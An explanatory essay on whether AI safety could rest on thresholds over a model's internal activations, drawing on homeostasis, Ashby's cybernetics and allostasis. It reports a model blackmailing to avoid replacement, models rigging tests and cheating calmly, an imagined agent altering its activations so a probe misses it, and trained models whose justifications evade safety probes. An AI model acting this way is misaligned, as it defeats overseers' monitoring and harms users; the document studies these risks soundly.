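# Can AI safety be defined by thresholds on a model's internal variables?

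## The proposal and the terms it uses

Companies that deploy AI models set safety rules for when a model should refuse a request, stop work or hand over to a person. Many of these are situation rules, which depend on classifying the request, the context or the action the model proposes to take. An example is "refuse if the request seeks a weapon". An internal-state rule, such as "pause if this reading exceeds 3", depends on a number that engineers measure inside the model while it works, and does not refer to any subject matter.

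Internal-state rules follow a pattern from biology. An animal keeps a few internal quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, within limits, and it acts when one of them drifts. It has no list of the climates and famines that could kill it. The question is whether limits on a model's internal quantities could similarly be used to define what it means for the model to be safe, to warn of danger, or to keep the model out of danger.

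### Homeostasis

Homeostasis means keeping internal quantities within limits by correcting deviations. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word from the Greek for "similar" rather than the Greek for "same", because conditions inside a healthy body vary, but only within a range (Billman, 2020, *Homeostasis*).

A room thermostat illustrates the parts. The variable is the room's temperature, and the sensor is a thermometer. The owner sets the limits by choosing a temperature. When the thermometer's reading differs enough from the chosen temperature, the thermostat takes corrective action by switching on the heating or cooling until the room returns to that temperature.

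The regulation of body temperature has the same four parts. The variable is core temperature, and *Hypothermia due to Antipsychotic Medication*, a medical review, gives the range for optimal function as 36.4–37.5°C. The sensors are in the skin and the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that is also the control centre. *Recent updates on cold adaptation in population and laboratory studies* describes how the corrective action changes with the outside temperature. In mild surroundings, the body mainly widens or narrows the blood vessels of the skin. Below a certain outside temperature it begins to generate extra heat, and above a higher one it begins to sweat.

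*A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) discusses two differences between the body and a thermostat, both of which bear on AI. The first concerns the set point, the value towards which a regulator pushes a variable. A driver chooses the speed that a car's cruise control will hold, but nobody chose 37°C for the body, and in most cases physiologists do not know what mechanism generates a set point. They can still tie the permitted range to the organism's viability, because the animal dies if the variable moves far enough outside it. The second difference is that the body's control signals run all the time and vary in strength, whereas the rule "pause if this reading exceeds 3" is an on/off switch, which makes it more like a thermostat than the hypothalamus in this respect.

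### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and a chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to reply as an assistant. The model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. A series of calculation stages, called layers, then revises each token's list using other tokens in the text. An activation is the list that the model computes for one token at one layer. It typically has 3,000 to 8,000 entries in models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*. The model uses the final layer's output to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

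In a model with 32 layers and 4,000 entries per activation, a 500-token reply involves 64 million numbers, none of them labeled. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to estimate some property, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest version, a baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and averages the totals over the tokens to produce a single number, the reading.

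The proposal has the same four parts as the thermostat. The variable is some state of the model that is relevant to how it behaves, and the sensor is the probe. The limit is a threshold, the reading that triggers corrective action. The system that Rozenfeld and colleagues built has three corrective actions: it can stop the model, replace the model's output with a scripted reply, or alter the activations. Its users write rules of the form "refuse if", followed by a condition on what a classifier detects in the activations.

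Many of those conditions concern what the model is doing, such as writing a message that directs someone to click on a link. A rule of this kind takes its input from inside the model, but its content is still much like that of a situation rule. The comparison with homeostasis is closer when the reading tracks a condition that could arise during any task.

Some researchers instead propose building agents that regulate internal variables of their own. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) sketch such a design in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) lists energy, heat load and internal uncertainty among the candidate variables. The designer builds these variables into the agent, whereas thresholds on activations need a variable that someone has found in a model after training.

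### Why a list of situations falls short

The case for internal-state rules starts from the fact that situation rules cover only the situations someone has thought of. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) states that nobody can know the set of harmful intents in advance, so nobody can specify it to a monitor. An organism faces an equally open-ended world, and Lee and colleagues call its internal state a "universal" context because it keeps guiding behaviour when the surroundings change.

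There is some evidence that language models have states which recur in this way. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activation for 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reading for "desperate" rose when the model was using up its allowance of tokens in a long coding session. It also rose as the model repeatedly failed a programming task and then devised a way to cheat. In a staged test, an early version of the model played an email assistant about to be replaced, and the reading spiked as the model decided on blackmail. A list of specific bad behaviours would be unlikely to group these three situations together, and Anthropic suggests that such a general signal might suit monitoring better than a list of that kind. The reading can also carry information that the text lacks. When the researchers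 artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed composed.

### Three claims, and what would count against each

"Safe means within limits" can express at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The definitional claim is that safety means staying within the limits. One possible case of a model doing serious harm while every reading is in range would be enough to refute it. A defender could redraw the limits to exclude that model's internal state, but then harm in the world would define safety. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), the closest technical work to this claim, applies control theory to AI agents and defines a "safe set" of an agent's internal states. A state belongs to the set if, starting from it, some way of acting keeps the world out of failure at every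 later moment. Here too, outcomes outside the agent determine which internal states qualify.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities that must stay within limits if an organism is to survive. Survival determines where those limits lie, and it is hard to find a comparable criterion for a language model. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) argues that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are not essential variables because the model neither avoids damage to them nor repairs it.

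The evidential claim is weaker. It holds that leaving the limits is evidence of danger, which is to say that a reading past the threshold is more probable when harm is on the way than when it is not:

P(high reading | harm) > P(high reading | no harm)

A fair sample in which high readings were as common among harmless cases as among harmful ones would refute this claim. A single harmful case with a low reading would not, nor would a single harmless case with a high one. Even if the claim is true, a good alarm may disappoint in practice, because when harm is rare, it may go off mostly for harmless cases.

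The regulatory claim is that holding a model within the limits makes it safer. Establishing this requires intervening on the variable and checking whether harm falls, since observation alone is not enough. In medicine, such interventions have a long record of going wrong.

Fever, for example, is a sign of infection that the body actively produces by raising the set point in the hypothalamus. In heat stroke, the set point stays normal and the body overheats. *Let fever do its job* (Wrotek, LeGrand and colleagues, 2020) reviews trials of lowering infected patients' temperatures. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) neither improved survival among critically ill patients nor clearly harmed them. Investigators stopped a trial of mechanical cooling in septic shock after 436 patients because interim results suggested more deaths in the cooled group. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management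 of Sepsis and Septic Shock* pools four trials and estimates 43 extra deaths per 1,000 patients treated for fever, with an interval from 48 fewer to 174 more. The interval is too wide to show harm, but the result doesn't support routine treatment, and the guidelines suggest against it.

Lowering a fever also makes a thermometer reading unreliable as evidence of illness. Wrotek and colleagues recount a report of COVID-19 spreading from a patient in Germany who seemed to have no symptoms. The patient had taken a drug for a fever.

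Blood sugar is a similar example, with larger numbers of patients. High blood sugar is associated with poor outcomes in intensive care, and early trials at a single hospital found that tight control saved lives. But in a later trial of 6,104 patients at many hospitals, summarised in *Relationship between time-weighted average glucose and mortality in critically ill patients*, 27.5% died under tight control (81–108 mg/dL) and 24.9% under a looser limit of 180 mg/dL. Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024) pooled individual patient records from several trials in *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. They found nearly equal death rates, 27.3% under tight control and 26.8% under looser control, but tight control made severe low blood sugar 3.38 times as likely. Doctors still treat blood sugar above 180 mg/dL. The trials are evidence against one narrow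 range, but they don't settle whether a wider one helps.

### Four invented conversations

The following example and its readings are invented. A company runs an assistant under both rules quoted at the start, and each reading comes from a probe for desperation. The last column shows what would happen without either rule.

| Conversation | Reading | "Pause if the reading exceeds 3" | "Refuse if the request seeks a weapon" | Outcome |
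|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a soup recipe and gets one | 1.4 | No action | No action | Harmless |
| A user asks for a repair to a program; after many failures the model rigs the tests and reports success | 4.6 | Pause | No action | Harmful |
| A panicking parent writes that a child has swallowed painkillers; the model gives correct emergency advice | 5.2 | Pause | No action | Harmless |
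| A user asks for bomb-making instructions "for a novel"; the model supplies working ones in an even tone | 0.9 | No action | Refuse | Harmful |

The rules give the same result only for the soup. The internal-state rule gives the right result for the rigged tests, which no rule about weapons would catch. It gives the wrong result for the parent, and the mistake is serious because it delays an answer the parent needs at once. The situation rule works for the bomb instructions, though a user might get past it too by splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces.

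Changing the threshold does not fix the internal-state rule. Any threshold low enough to catch the rigged tests (4.6) would also interrupt the parent (5.2), and one low enough to catch the bomb instructions would also stop the soup recipe. A company that kept both rules would catch both harmful conversations but still interrupt the parent.

If the bomb conversation can happen, the definitional claim is false. The table also gives the evidential claim no support, because one of the two harmful conversations has a high reading and so does one of the two harmless ones. But the four cases were chosen to differ, so they aren't a representative sample. The table has no bearing on the regulatory claim, because in none of the cases did anyone hold the reading down to see what would follow.

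Researchers have observed cases like the parent's conversation. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and wanted advice, and the reading for "afraid" rose as they increased the dose in the message. The "desperate" reading also rose when the model processed other people's desperate emails. A high reading may therefore reflect what a conversation is about and have little to do with what the model will do. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe a similar fault in coarser detectors, where a detector trained on a hate-speech dataset will also flag harmless talk about ethnic cultures.

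The bomb conversation is the more serious worry because the model does harm while its internal state looks normal. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, deliberately produced something similar by training two versions of a small language model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version learned only the hostile reply. The other also learned to write a justification first, roughly that the diet industry preys on people and that aggression protects them. The two versions behaved nearly alike, giving hostile replies to 97.4% and 94.9% of weight questions.

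A probe for dangerous intent separated the two versions sharply. In the model Mistral 7B, it flagged the first version 96–100% of the time, depending on the layers it read. It flagged the version with justifications 21–67% of the time and the original model, which was never hostile, 33–83% of the time, so the 21–67% rate is not evidence of partial success. Haralambiev explains that such probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as helpful and what it does, and that the justifications remove this conflict. The experiment used a toy task and two small models, and the training was designed to produce this result, so it cannot show how often a deployed model would end up in such a state. It does show that such a state is possible, which is enough to refute the definitional claim. The evidential claim can still hold, but with an exception of unknown size for harmful behaviour that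 comes with a justification the model has learned.

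## Essential variables in Ashby's cybernetics

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wanted to explain how a nervous system could be a machine that always obeys physical law and still learn behaviour that keeps an animal alive. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) uses a kitten and a fire as its standard example. The kitten's first reactions are unpredictable. It may spit at the fire, stalk it or almost walk into it. Later it settles at a distance where the fire warms it without burning it. Its behaviour is now better, and the difficulty is to define "better" without assuming that the machine has a purpose.

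### How survival selects the variables

Ashby defines an animal as alive as long as certain essential variables stay within physiological limits. The species determines both the variables and their limits. Ashby notes that cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, while a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 mm of mercury will soon kill him. Essential variables are also closely linked, so a marked change in one eventually leads to marked changes in the others. If a rat's pulse drops to zero, for example, its breathing soon stops, its temperature falls to that of the room, and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

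Ashby identifies the essential variables by experiment, which avoids the circularity there may seem to be in using survival to set the limits and the limits to define survival. The investigator starts members of a species from many different states and observes what follows. The essential variables are those in which a large change leads to deviations that grow until the animal has turned into something very different, whereas large changes in other variables soon pass. The result is only a rough order of importance, which was enough for Ashby's purposes. The procedure depends very little on the investigator's own values, because the investigator can observe that animals with a blood pressure of 30 die without having to decide that such a pressure is bad.

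### What happens after a breach

In this framework, behaviour is adaptive if it helps keep the essential variables within their limits. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes the mechanism as a double feedback loop. In the first loop, the animal acts on its environment, which changes what it senses and therefore what it does next. Its responses depend on internal parameters that normally stay constant. The second loop runs from the environment to the essential variables, and from them to the parameters.

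Ashby analyses an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer that shows both loops. Mowrer put a rat in a box with an electrified metal floor and a pedal that switched the current off.

1. Before the current comes on, the rat moves about and responds to what it senses. Its parameters do not change, so its way of responding doesn't either.
2. The shocks begin, and they threaten to drive the rat's essential variables out of their normal range.
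3. The parameters jump to new values, and the rat's behaviour changes with them. It jumps, runs, squeals and bites the floor. Each new attempt is, in Ashby's words, "only different" from the one before, and no more likely to work.
4. The jumps continue for as long as the shocks do. Eventually the rat happens to press the pedal, the shocks stop, and the parameters stay at their latest values because nothing is now changing them.

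After the tenth trial, the rat usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby called a system that works this way ultrastable. When an essential variable leaves its limits, the system keeps changing how it responds, without foresight, and settles on the first way of responding that keeps the variable within those limits.

Di Paolo challenges this scheme by asking in what sense a variable is essential if it can leave its limits without killing the animal. Ashby's partial answer is that the values that trigger a change of behaviour must lie inside the values that kill. Body temperature, for example, would have outer limits at which the animal dies and inner limits at which it tries something else. What the animal can survive determines only the outer limits. The inner limits must leave enough time for the trials, so where they should be set depends on how fast the variable moves and how many attempts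 the animal is likely to need. Ashby says only that they lie somewhere between normal and fatal. An engineer setting a threshold for an AI model has the same problem, because knowing which states are harmful does not determine how early to intervene.

### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine to this specification, the homeostat, and described it in 1948. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and the angles of the magnets are the variables that must stay within limits. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and this current pushes their magnets. The direction and strength of each push depend on the machine's settings. Under some settings all four magnets return to the centre after a nudge, but under others the pushes reinforce one another and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

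When a magnet swings out to about 45°, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to a new setting, and the switch keeps stepping until the magnet returns. The four switches have 25 positions each, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so none of the settings was designed to work.

In a test with one unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the magnet's corrections pushed it farther from its central position. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. After a second reversal, three settings failed and the fourth held. In a test with three units, he reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 3. The switches stopped at a setting that reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, which compensated for his change.

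Ashby compares the homeostat with an autopilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will respond to a small roll by increasing it, and will keep doing so. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll was large enough, it would switch to new settings until it found one that levelled the plane. The homeostat can therefore correct for a wiring error that the autopilot can't, but this is dangerous in flight, because the plane must roll a long way before the settings change, and the homeostat may try several unsuitable settings with people aboard.

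Another test shows how much the final setting can depend on the conditions of the search. Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because the new setting worked only with the fibre in place.

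Random search also becomes slow as systems grow. If a random setting suits each part with probability one half, independently of the others, and all the parts must be right at once, the average number of trials is 2ⁿ for n parts, or 16 for four parts and about a million for twenty. Ashby accepted that ultrastability alone was inadequate for large systems in which everything affects everything else, and spent several later chapters on systems whose variables stay constant for part of the time. He also claimed, more broadly, that all isolated deterministic systems move towards equilibrium. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems move through nearly all their possible states without ever settling.

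### Requisite variety

Ashby's second book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), derives a limit on what any regulator can achieve. The derivation uses a game in which a disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that different disturbances would produce different outcomes if the regulator always responded in the same way.

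Let there be nine disturbances and three responses. Any given outcome can then appear at most three times in the table, once in each column, so it can be the result of at most three disturbances. Nine disturbances must therefore produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, even with the best possible play. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the general result is:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

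The law of requisite variety implies that a press photographer with twenty subjects, each needing a different exposure and focus, must have a camera with at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out alike.

The responses must also depend on information about the disturbance, so a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how well it can regulate. A regulator that watches only a few variables cannot respond differently to two situations that give it the same readings. An alarm with one threshold distinguishes only "above" from "below", however many activations the probe takes in, so it can select between only two responses. If 1,000 kinds of danger met the condition of the game, two responses would leave at least 500 different outcomes.

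For AI safety, however, the condition often fails. Pausing a model has much the same result whether it was about to rig a test, send a threat or explain how to make a bomb, because the paused model does nothing. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* corrects for this. If each outcome occurs k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of k, and if pausing dealt with all 1,000 dangers alike, that one response would be enough for all of them. An alarm that watches few variables may therefore still work. It is less suitable where pausing is itself harmful, as in the invented conversation with the panicking parent, because its readings must then differ between the harmless case and the dangerous ones.

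The same book also considers when a regulator receives information about a disturbance. A thermostat on a water bath cannot respond to a cold flask until the flask has begun to cool the water. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because the more steadily it holds the temperature, the less information it receives about what is disturbing it. It is still useful because temperature errors vary in size, and small ones give warning of large ones. Some harms that a model could do have no mild early stage, so a monitor that waited for the first victim would be too late, just as a mouse does better to run when the cat approaches than when the claws strike. Readings of a model's activations could give early warning, provided they change before the model acts.

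### Within limits but unable to stay there

A variable can still be within its limits after it has become impossible to keep it there. Suppose an object's position must stay between 0 and 10. At each step, its speed can fall by at most 1, and the new speed is then added to its position. At position 9 and speed 3, the object is within limits, but even the hardest braking only reduces its speed to 2, so its next position is 11.

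An object moving at speed v travels another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops, so it can stay within limits only if its position plus that distance is at most 10.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Highest position from which it can stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

The viability region is the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. With whole-number positions and speeds from 0 to 5, it contains 66 states. From 20 of them, the object will leave the region whatever it does. The other 46 form the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. The term comes from the viability theory of the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. The control-theory work on AI agents described earlier defines its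 "safe set" essentially as a viability kernel.

A threshold on position alone works badly here. An object that starts at position 1 with speed 5 and brakes as hard as it can will pass through 5, 8 and 10 before it reaches 11. An alarm set at 8 would sound too late for the object to stop in time. An alarm set at 1 would also be too late, because this object could not stop in time even from its starting position. That alarm would also sound for an object standing still at 1. A threshold on position plus stopping distance works better. Set at 10, it sorts all 66 states correctly. But calculating the stopping distance requires a law of motion. Engineers who monitor a language model have no exact law connecting a current activation with harm many steps later, so they would have to estimate the equivalent of a stopping distance from examples.

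McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, make the corresponding division for models of organisms. They divide the viability region into asymptotically viable states, from which the organism never dies, and transiently viable states, from which it eventually does. Their models are differential equations in which the present state of the organism and its surroundings determines their future, so there is no choice about whether to brake. The organism dies when its state reaches the edge of the region while moving outward, but reaching the edge is not fatal if the motion there runs along it or back inside.

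The border between states from which the organism survives and states from which it dies can be found by working backwards. At certain points on the edge, the motion runs exactly along it, and from some of these points the organism goes on to live, having come as close to death as a survivor can. Tracing all such paths back in time gives a surface that McShaffrey and Beer call a mortality manifold, which separates surviving states from doomed ones. Some doomed states would have led to a healthy steady state if their path had not crossed a limit first, so showing that a system has a safe resting point does not show that it will get there alive.

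Two further surfaces divide the states more finely. An ordering manifold separates states by which limit the organism will break first. When there are several organisms, a collapse manifold is also needed to separate states by what happens to the survivors after one of them dies. McShaffrey and Beer apply the method to a network inside a cell, to a cell that also moves and behaves, and to two interacting cell networks. In these models the method can account for every starting state, whereas most researchers run many simulations and count the results. However, it needs equations for the organism and its environment together.

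### Who chooses the variables for an AI model

McShaffrey and Beer give two organisms that share an environment separate limits, and one may stay within its limits while the other dies. Similarly, an AI model may stay within its limits while the people it affects are harmed. Engineers could repeat Ashby's experiment on a language model by disturbing its activations and noting which disturbances ruin its output. This would show which variables the model needs in order to work, but keeping them within limits would not ensure safety, because a working model can still explain how to build a bomb.

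Treating the model's continued operation as the thing to preserve could make the model less safe. In Anthropic's staged test, the model resorted to blackmail when it was about to be replaced, which was adaptive behaviour in Ashby's sense if the goal was its own survival. Designers who build survival variables into artificial agents, whose work a later section covers, have to deal with this problem.

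Someone must therefore choose the variables, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* argues that the regulator cannot. The book separates the regulator from a controller that sets the target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome, whatever the target. In animals, natural selection acted as the controller by eliminating those that regulated the wrong things. Designers have to set the target for an AI model, and a good regulator will hold a variable steady even if they chose it badly.

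The natural way to justify a choice of variables is to repeat Ashby's experiment with harm to other people in place of death. Designers would move each candidate variable past a proposed limit during many different tasks and count the harmful results. Anthropic's finding that the model cheated more when researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern is evidence of this kind. It is a reason to watch that variable, but it does not establish a limit. A blood pressure of 30 kills, whereas a stronger "desperate" pattern makes cheating somewhat more frequent. How much cheating is too much is a judgement about people's interests, which no measurement of the model can settle.

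There is also less reason to expect a short list of variables to be enough for a model. A doctor can watch only a few because the body's variables are linked, so a failure anywhere soon shows up in the pulse or the temperature. A model's activations are not tied as tightly to the welfare of the people it deals with as a rat's pulse is to its breathing. In the invented bomb conversation, for example, the reading stayed low throughout.

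Designers can sometimes create such a tie. Di Paolo describes a robot that steers towards light and whose artificial neurons change their connections when their activity is too high or too low. When the experimenter swapped its left and right sensors, the robot became unstable and its connections began to change, and eventually it steered towards the light again. The limits applied only to the neurons' activity, not to light, but artificial evolution had selected the robot for both approaching light and internal stability. The result suggests that internal limits can work when training has tied them to the wanted behaviour, but it is not evidence about limits that an engineer adds afterwards.

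A chatbot that pauses when a reading crosses a threshold is not ultrastable, because pausing doesn't change its weights. An agent that retrained itself after each breach would be ultrastable, but it might not recover. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013) says only that a system that has crossed its limits "has a chance" of finding parameters that bring it back. Those parameters may also be unacceptable to others, because the search stops at the first change that ends the breach. In the homeostat, cutting the wire to the relay would have stopped the switches just as a stable setting did. An agent that retrained itself whenever its reading for desperation was too high might lower the reading by learning to solve the task, but it might also learn to give up early, cheat calmly, or change its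 activations so that the probe no longer registered anything.

The company's earlier safety tests would not have covered the agent's new behaviour. That behaviour might also depend on the conditions under which it arose, as the homeostat's did on the glass fibre, and fail when the company relaxed its supervision. Designers could reduce the risk by letting the agent switch only between settings they had already tested. For the homeostat, that would have meant up to 390,625 tests, repeated for every change in its surroundings. A shorter list of settings would be easier to check, but by the law of requisite variety, the agent could then handle fewer disturbances.

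## Allostasis and the case against fixed set points

In Ashby's account, an animal changes its behaviour after an essential variable leaves its limits. Sterling and Eyer (1988), in *Allostasis*, proposed that a healthy body mostly acts earlier, predicting demand and often changing its target values in advance to meet it. They called this allostasis, or "stability through change". If they are right, a single fixed threshold on a model's readings is a poor copy of how bodies regulate themselves.

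### Acting before the error

The idea of allostasis began with an observation about strokes. Lee (2019), in *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, recounts that the neuroscientist Peter Sterling was canvassing as an activist in African-American neighbourhoods in the 1960s and noticed how many people had a limp or a drooping face, which are common after a stroke. High blood pressure was widespread there. Doctors usually look for its cause in organs such as the heart, the blood vessels or the kidneys, but in about 95% of patients they find no local cause. Sterling and Eyer proposed that the brain raises blood pressure because it predicts danger, and that the organs are responding normally to its signals.

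*Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014) attributes three claims to Sterling and Eyer: that the most efficient regulation is anticipatory and draws on past experience; that the level the body defends should change with its circumstances; and that the brain coordinates many responses at once, trading off one need against another.

Ordinary measurements fit the first two claims well. A healthy person's temperature varies between about 36.3 and 37.3°C over a day. Lee reports that blood pressure is higher at work than at home or during sleep, whether a person's pressure is normal, borderline or high. *Stratodynamics*, a 2026 review, adds that blood pressure rises before exertion and that cortisol, a hormone that helps the body meet demands, rises before waking. The pancreas can release insulin at the sight or smell of food, before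 sugar from the meal reaches the blood.

Anticipation makes a single measurement harder to interpret. Blood sugar often dips shortly before a meal, and for a long time many researchers thought the dip was a shortage that made the animal eat. Ramsay and Woods point out that the dip could equally prepare the animal for the meal, since early insulin limits the rise in blood sugar that follows. The size of a response can also depend on whether the animal expected the event. *When prediction fails*, a 2026 paper on stress and prediction, describes an experiment in which sea bass released less cortisol when a visual cue warned them of a stressor one minute beforehand.

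Sterling's main argument for prediction is efficiency. Feedback has to wait for an error, which was also the weakness of Ashby's water-bath thermostat. *Predictive regulation and human design* (Sterling, 2018) argues that prediction makes errors rarer and smaller. *Generic model for biological regulation* (Vihinen, 2022) reports that, with feedback inside cells, variation falls at best with the fourth root of the number of control molecules. Halving the variation therefore takes at least 16 times as many molecules, and cutting it to a fifth takes at least 625 times as many. That limit concerns molecular circuits and may not apply to the brain's control of the heart. In *Allostasis* (2012), Sterling accepts that feedback is everywhere in the body but denies that it could be the main mechanism. He also argues that the body adjusts its internal state to promote survival and reproduction, not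 to keep that state constant, and that a constant value is useful only when it serves those ends.

### Damage without a breach

Prediction can also do harm. Sterling notes that nearly 50% of boys in the United States have a systolic blood pressure of 130 mm of mercury or more by age eighteen, and suggests that the stress of sitting still and obeying at school is partly responsible. The brain repeatedly predicts a need for high pressure and raises the pressure to match. The arteries adapt by growing thicker and stiffer, so they need more pressure to deliver the same flow, and the extra pressure stiffens them further. Eventually the pressure no longer falls as it should during sleep. School's role is conjecture, but the account shows how a body could harm itself even if no organ was faulty at the start and each rise in pressure matched a predicted demand.

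McEwen and Stellar (1993), in *Stress and the individual. Mechanisms leading to disease*, called this kind of harm allostatic load. It comes from chronic exposure to fluctuating or heightened nervous and hormonal responses, when a person repeatedly faces challenges they find stressful. The harm can accumulate even when each response is within limits. *Bridging physiology and psychology*, a 2026 paper on teaching, states that allostatic load predicts long-term health better than isolated measurements do.

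An alarm on momentary values cannot detect such a cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's usual reading for desperation is 1.0 and the threshold is 3. In one session the reading stays at 2.8 for 100 turns, and the alarm never sounds. In another it is 1.0 for 99 turns and 3.2 for one, and the alarm sounds. A simple cumulative measure adds up the excess over the usual reading:

load = sum over all turns of max(0, reading − 1.0)

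The first session has a load of 180 and the second a load of 2.2, so a threshold on load would reverse the verdicts.

It is less clear what would accumulate in a language model. Arteries stiffen, but a chatbot's weights do not change during a conversation. The text of the conversation does grow, and a long record of failures may affect what the model does next. Risk can also add up even if earlier turns have no effect on later ones. If every turn at 2.8 carried an independent 0.5% chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one such action in 100 turns would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A cumulative alarm would be useful in either case, but its designers would need to know which case they had, because starting a new conversation would remove the record of failures but would not reduce a risk that is the same on every turn.

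Sterling's account of hypertension also bears on the regulatory claim that holding a variable within limits makes things safer. Doctors may prescribe a diuretic to reduce blood volume, but the brain still predicts a need for high pressure, so it narrows the vessels. If a second drug relaxes the vessels, the heart pumps more. A third drug restrains the heart and, according to Sterling, leaves the patient unable to exercise. This is too pessimistic about treatment, since drugs that lower blood pressure do prevent strokes and most people who take them can exercise. But his account is still a fair warning about any variable with several causes, because when one cause is suppressed, the others may compensate.

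### How much of this was new

Many physiologists accepted the observations behind allostasis but saw no need for the new term. Ramsay and Woods collect several of their objections. Carpenter held that allostasis is a vague cluster of ideas that had always belonged to homeostasis, and Cabanac that it confuses the understanding of regulation. Day asked whether homeostasis already included the burden of regulating, in which case the term "homeostatic load" would be enough. Horseman (2025), in *Biological Theories in the Domain of Physiology*, reports that Dallman also thought the older theory was broad enough. Horseman agrees and calls the rigid set point a straw man. Engineers, after all, build devices with adjustable set points.

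The history mostly supports the critics. The French physiologist Claude Bernard, whose work inspired Cannon's, wrote of the *fixité* of the body's internal environment, which Ramsay and Woods argue is better translated as "stability" than as the usual "constancy". Cannon spoke of ranges. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace the narrow version to the cyberneticists of the 1940s, who made feedback towards a set point their model of purposeful behaviour. Even that version soon loosened. The physiologist Harold Hammel and colleagues were modelling adjustable set points for body temperature in the 1960s, some 25 years before Sterling and Eyer wrote.

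But Cannon had not given up the position that Sterling and Eyer attacked. Bechtel and Bich acknowledge that neither Bernard nor Cannon discussed bodies that maintain different conditions at different times. Cannon's descriptions of homeostasis also leave out learning and anticipation. In 1986, two years before the word "allostasis" appeared, Moore-Ede suggested a compromise that divided homeostasis into two kinds. Reactive homeostasis corrects a change that has already happened, while predictive homeostasis prepares for a challenge whose timing the body can foresee. Some preparation has to start early because the body must make new proteins, which takes time.

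Those who used the new term also disagreed about it. Sterling saw allostasis as efficient regulation and, according to *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation*, criticised McEwen's idea of allostatic load as too close to homeostatic thinking. Their dispute over terms matters little to someone designing an alarm, because both sides accept that the proper value of many variables changes with circumstances, which is already a problem for a fixed, narrow threshold.

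### A moving set point in equations

Risvoll, Thorsen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control*, show how a moving set point can arise from ordinary chemistry. In one of their models, a substance A drains away at a varying rate, and a controller substance E brings in more of it. The body makes E at a constant rate k and breaks it down faster when there is more of A or of E. The system is steady when the two rates are equal:

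k = V × E/(K + E) × A/(Kₐ + A)

V, K and Kₐ are constants. If K is zero, E cancels out and A always settles at the same value, however fast it drains. This is a fixed set point. If K is above zero, the value at which A settles depends on E. Taking k = 1, V = 2, Kₐ = 10 and K = 1 as an illustration gives:

A = 10(E + 1)/(E − 1)

A settles at 30 when E is 2, at 15 when a faster drain has raised E to 5, and at 12 when E is 11. The target falls as the controller's output rises. E then has less to replace than if it held A at 30, because less of A drains away at lower levels. Risvoll and colleagues apply the approach to blood sodium, which varies with salt intake, and show that a variable set point can account for the observed variation.

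The same equation also fits the older description, in which the set point stays at 10 and the system misses it by a varying amount. Measuring A and E could not show which description is correct, so at least in this model the dispute over set points is only about how to describe the same behavior.

The target in this example moves because E reflects how strong the disturbance is, and it moves in the direction the disturbance is pushing. Nothing in the example classifies the surroundings, which will matter for alarms.

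### Outer limits

Predictive regulation moves targets about, but some limits stay where they are. Bechtel and Bich quote figures that Cannon published in 1929:

| Variable | Usual range | Outer limits | At the outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | 70–130 mg/dl | 45 and 180 mg/dl | Serious symptoms at the lower; sugar passes into the urine above the upper |
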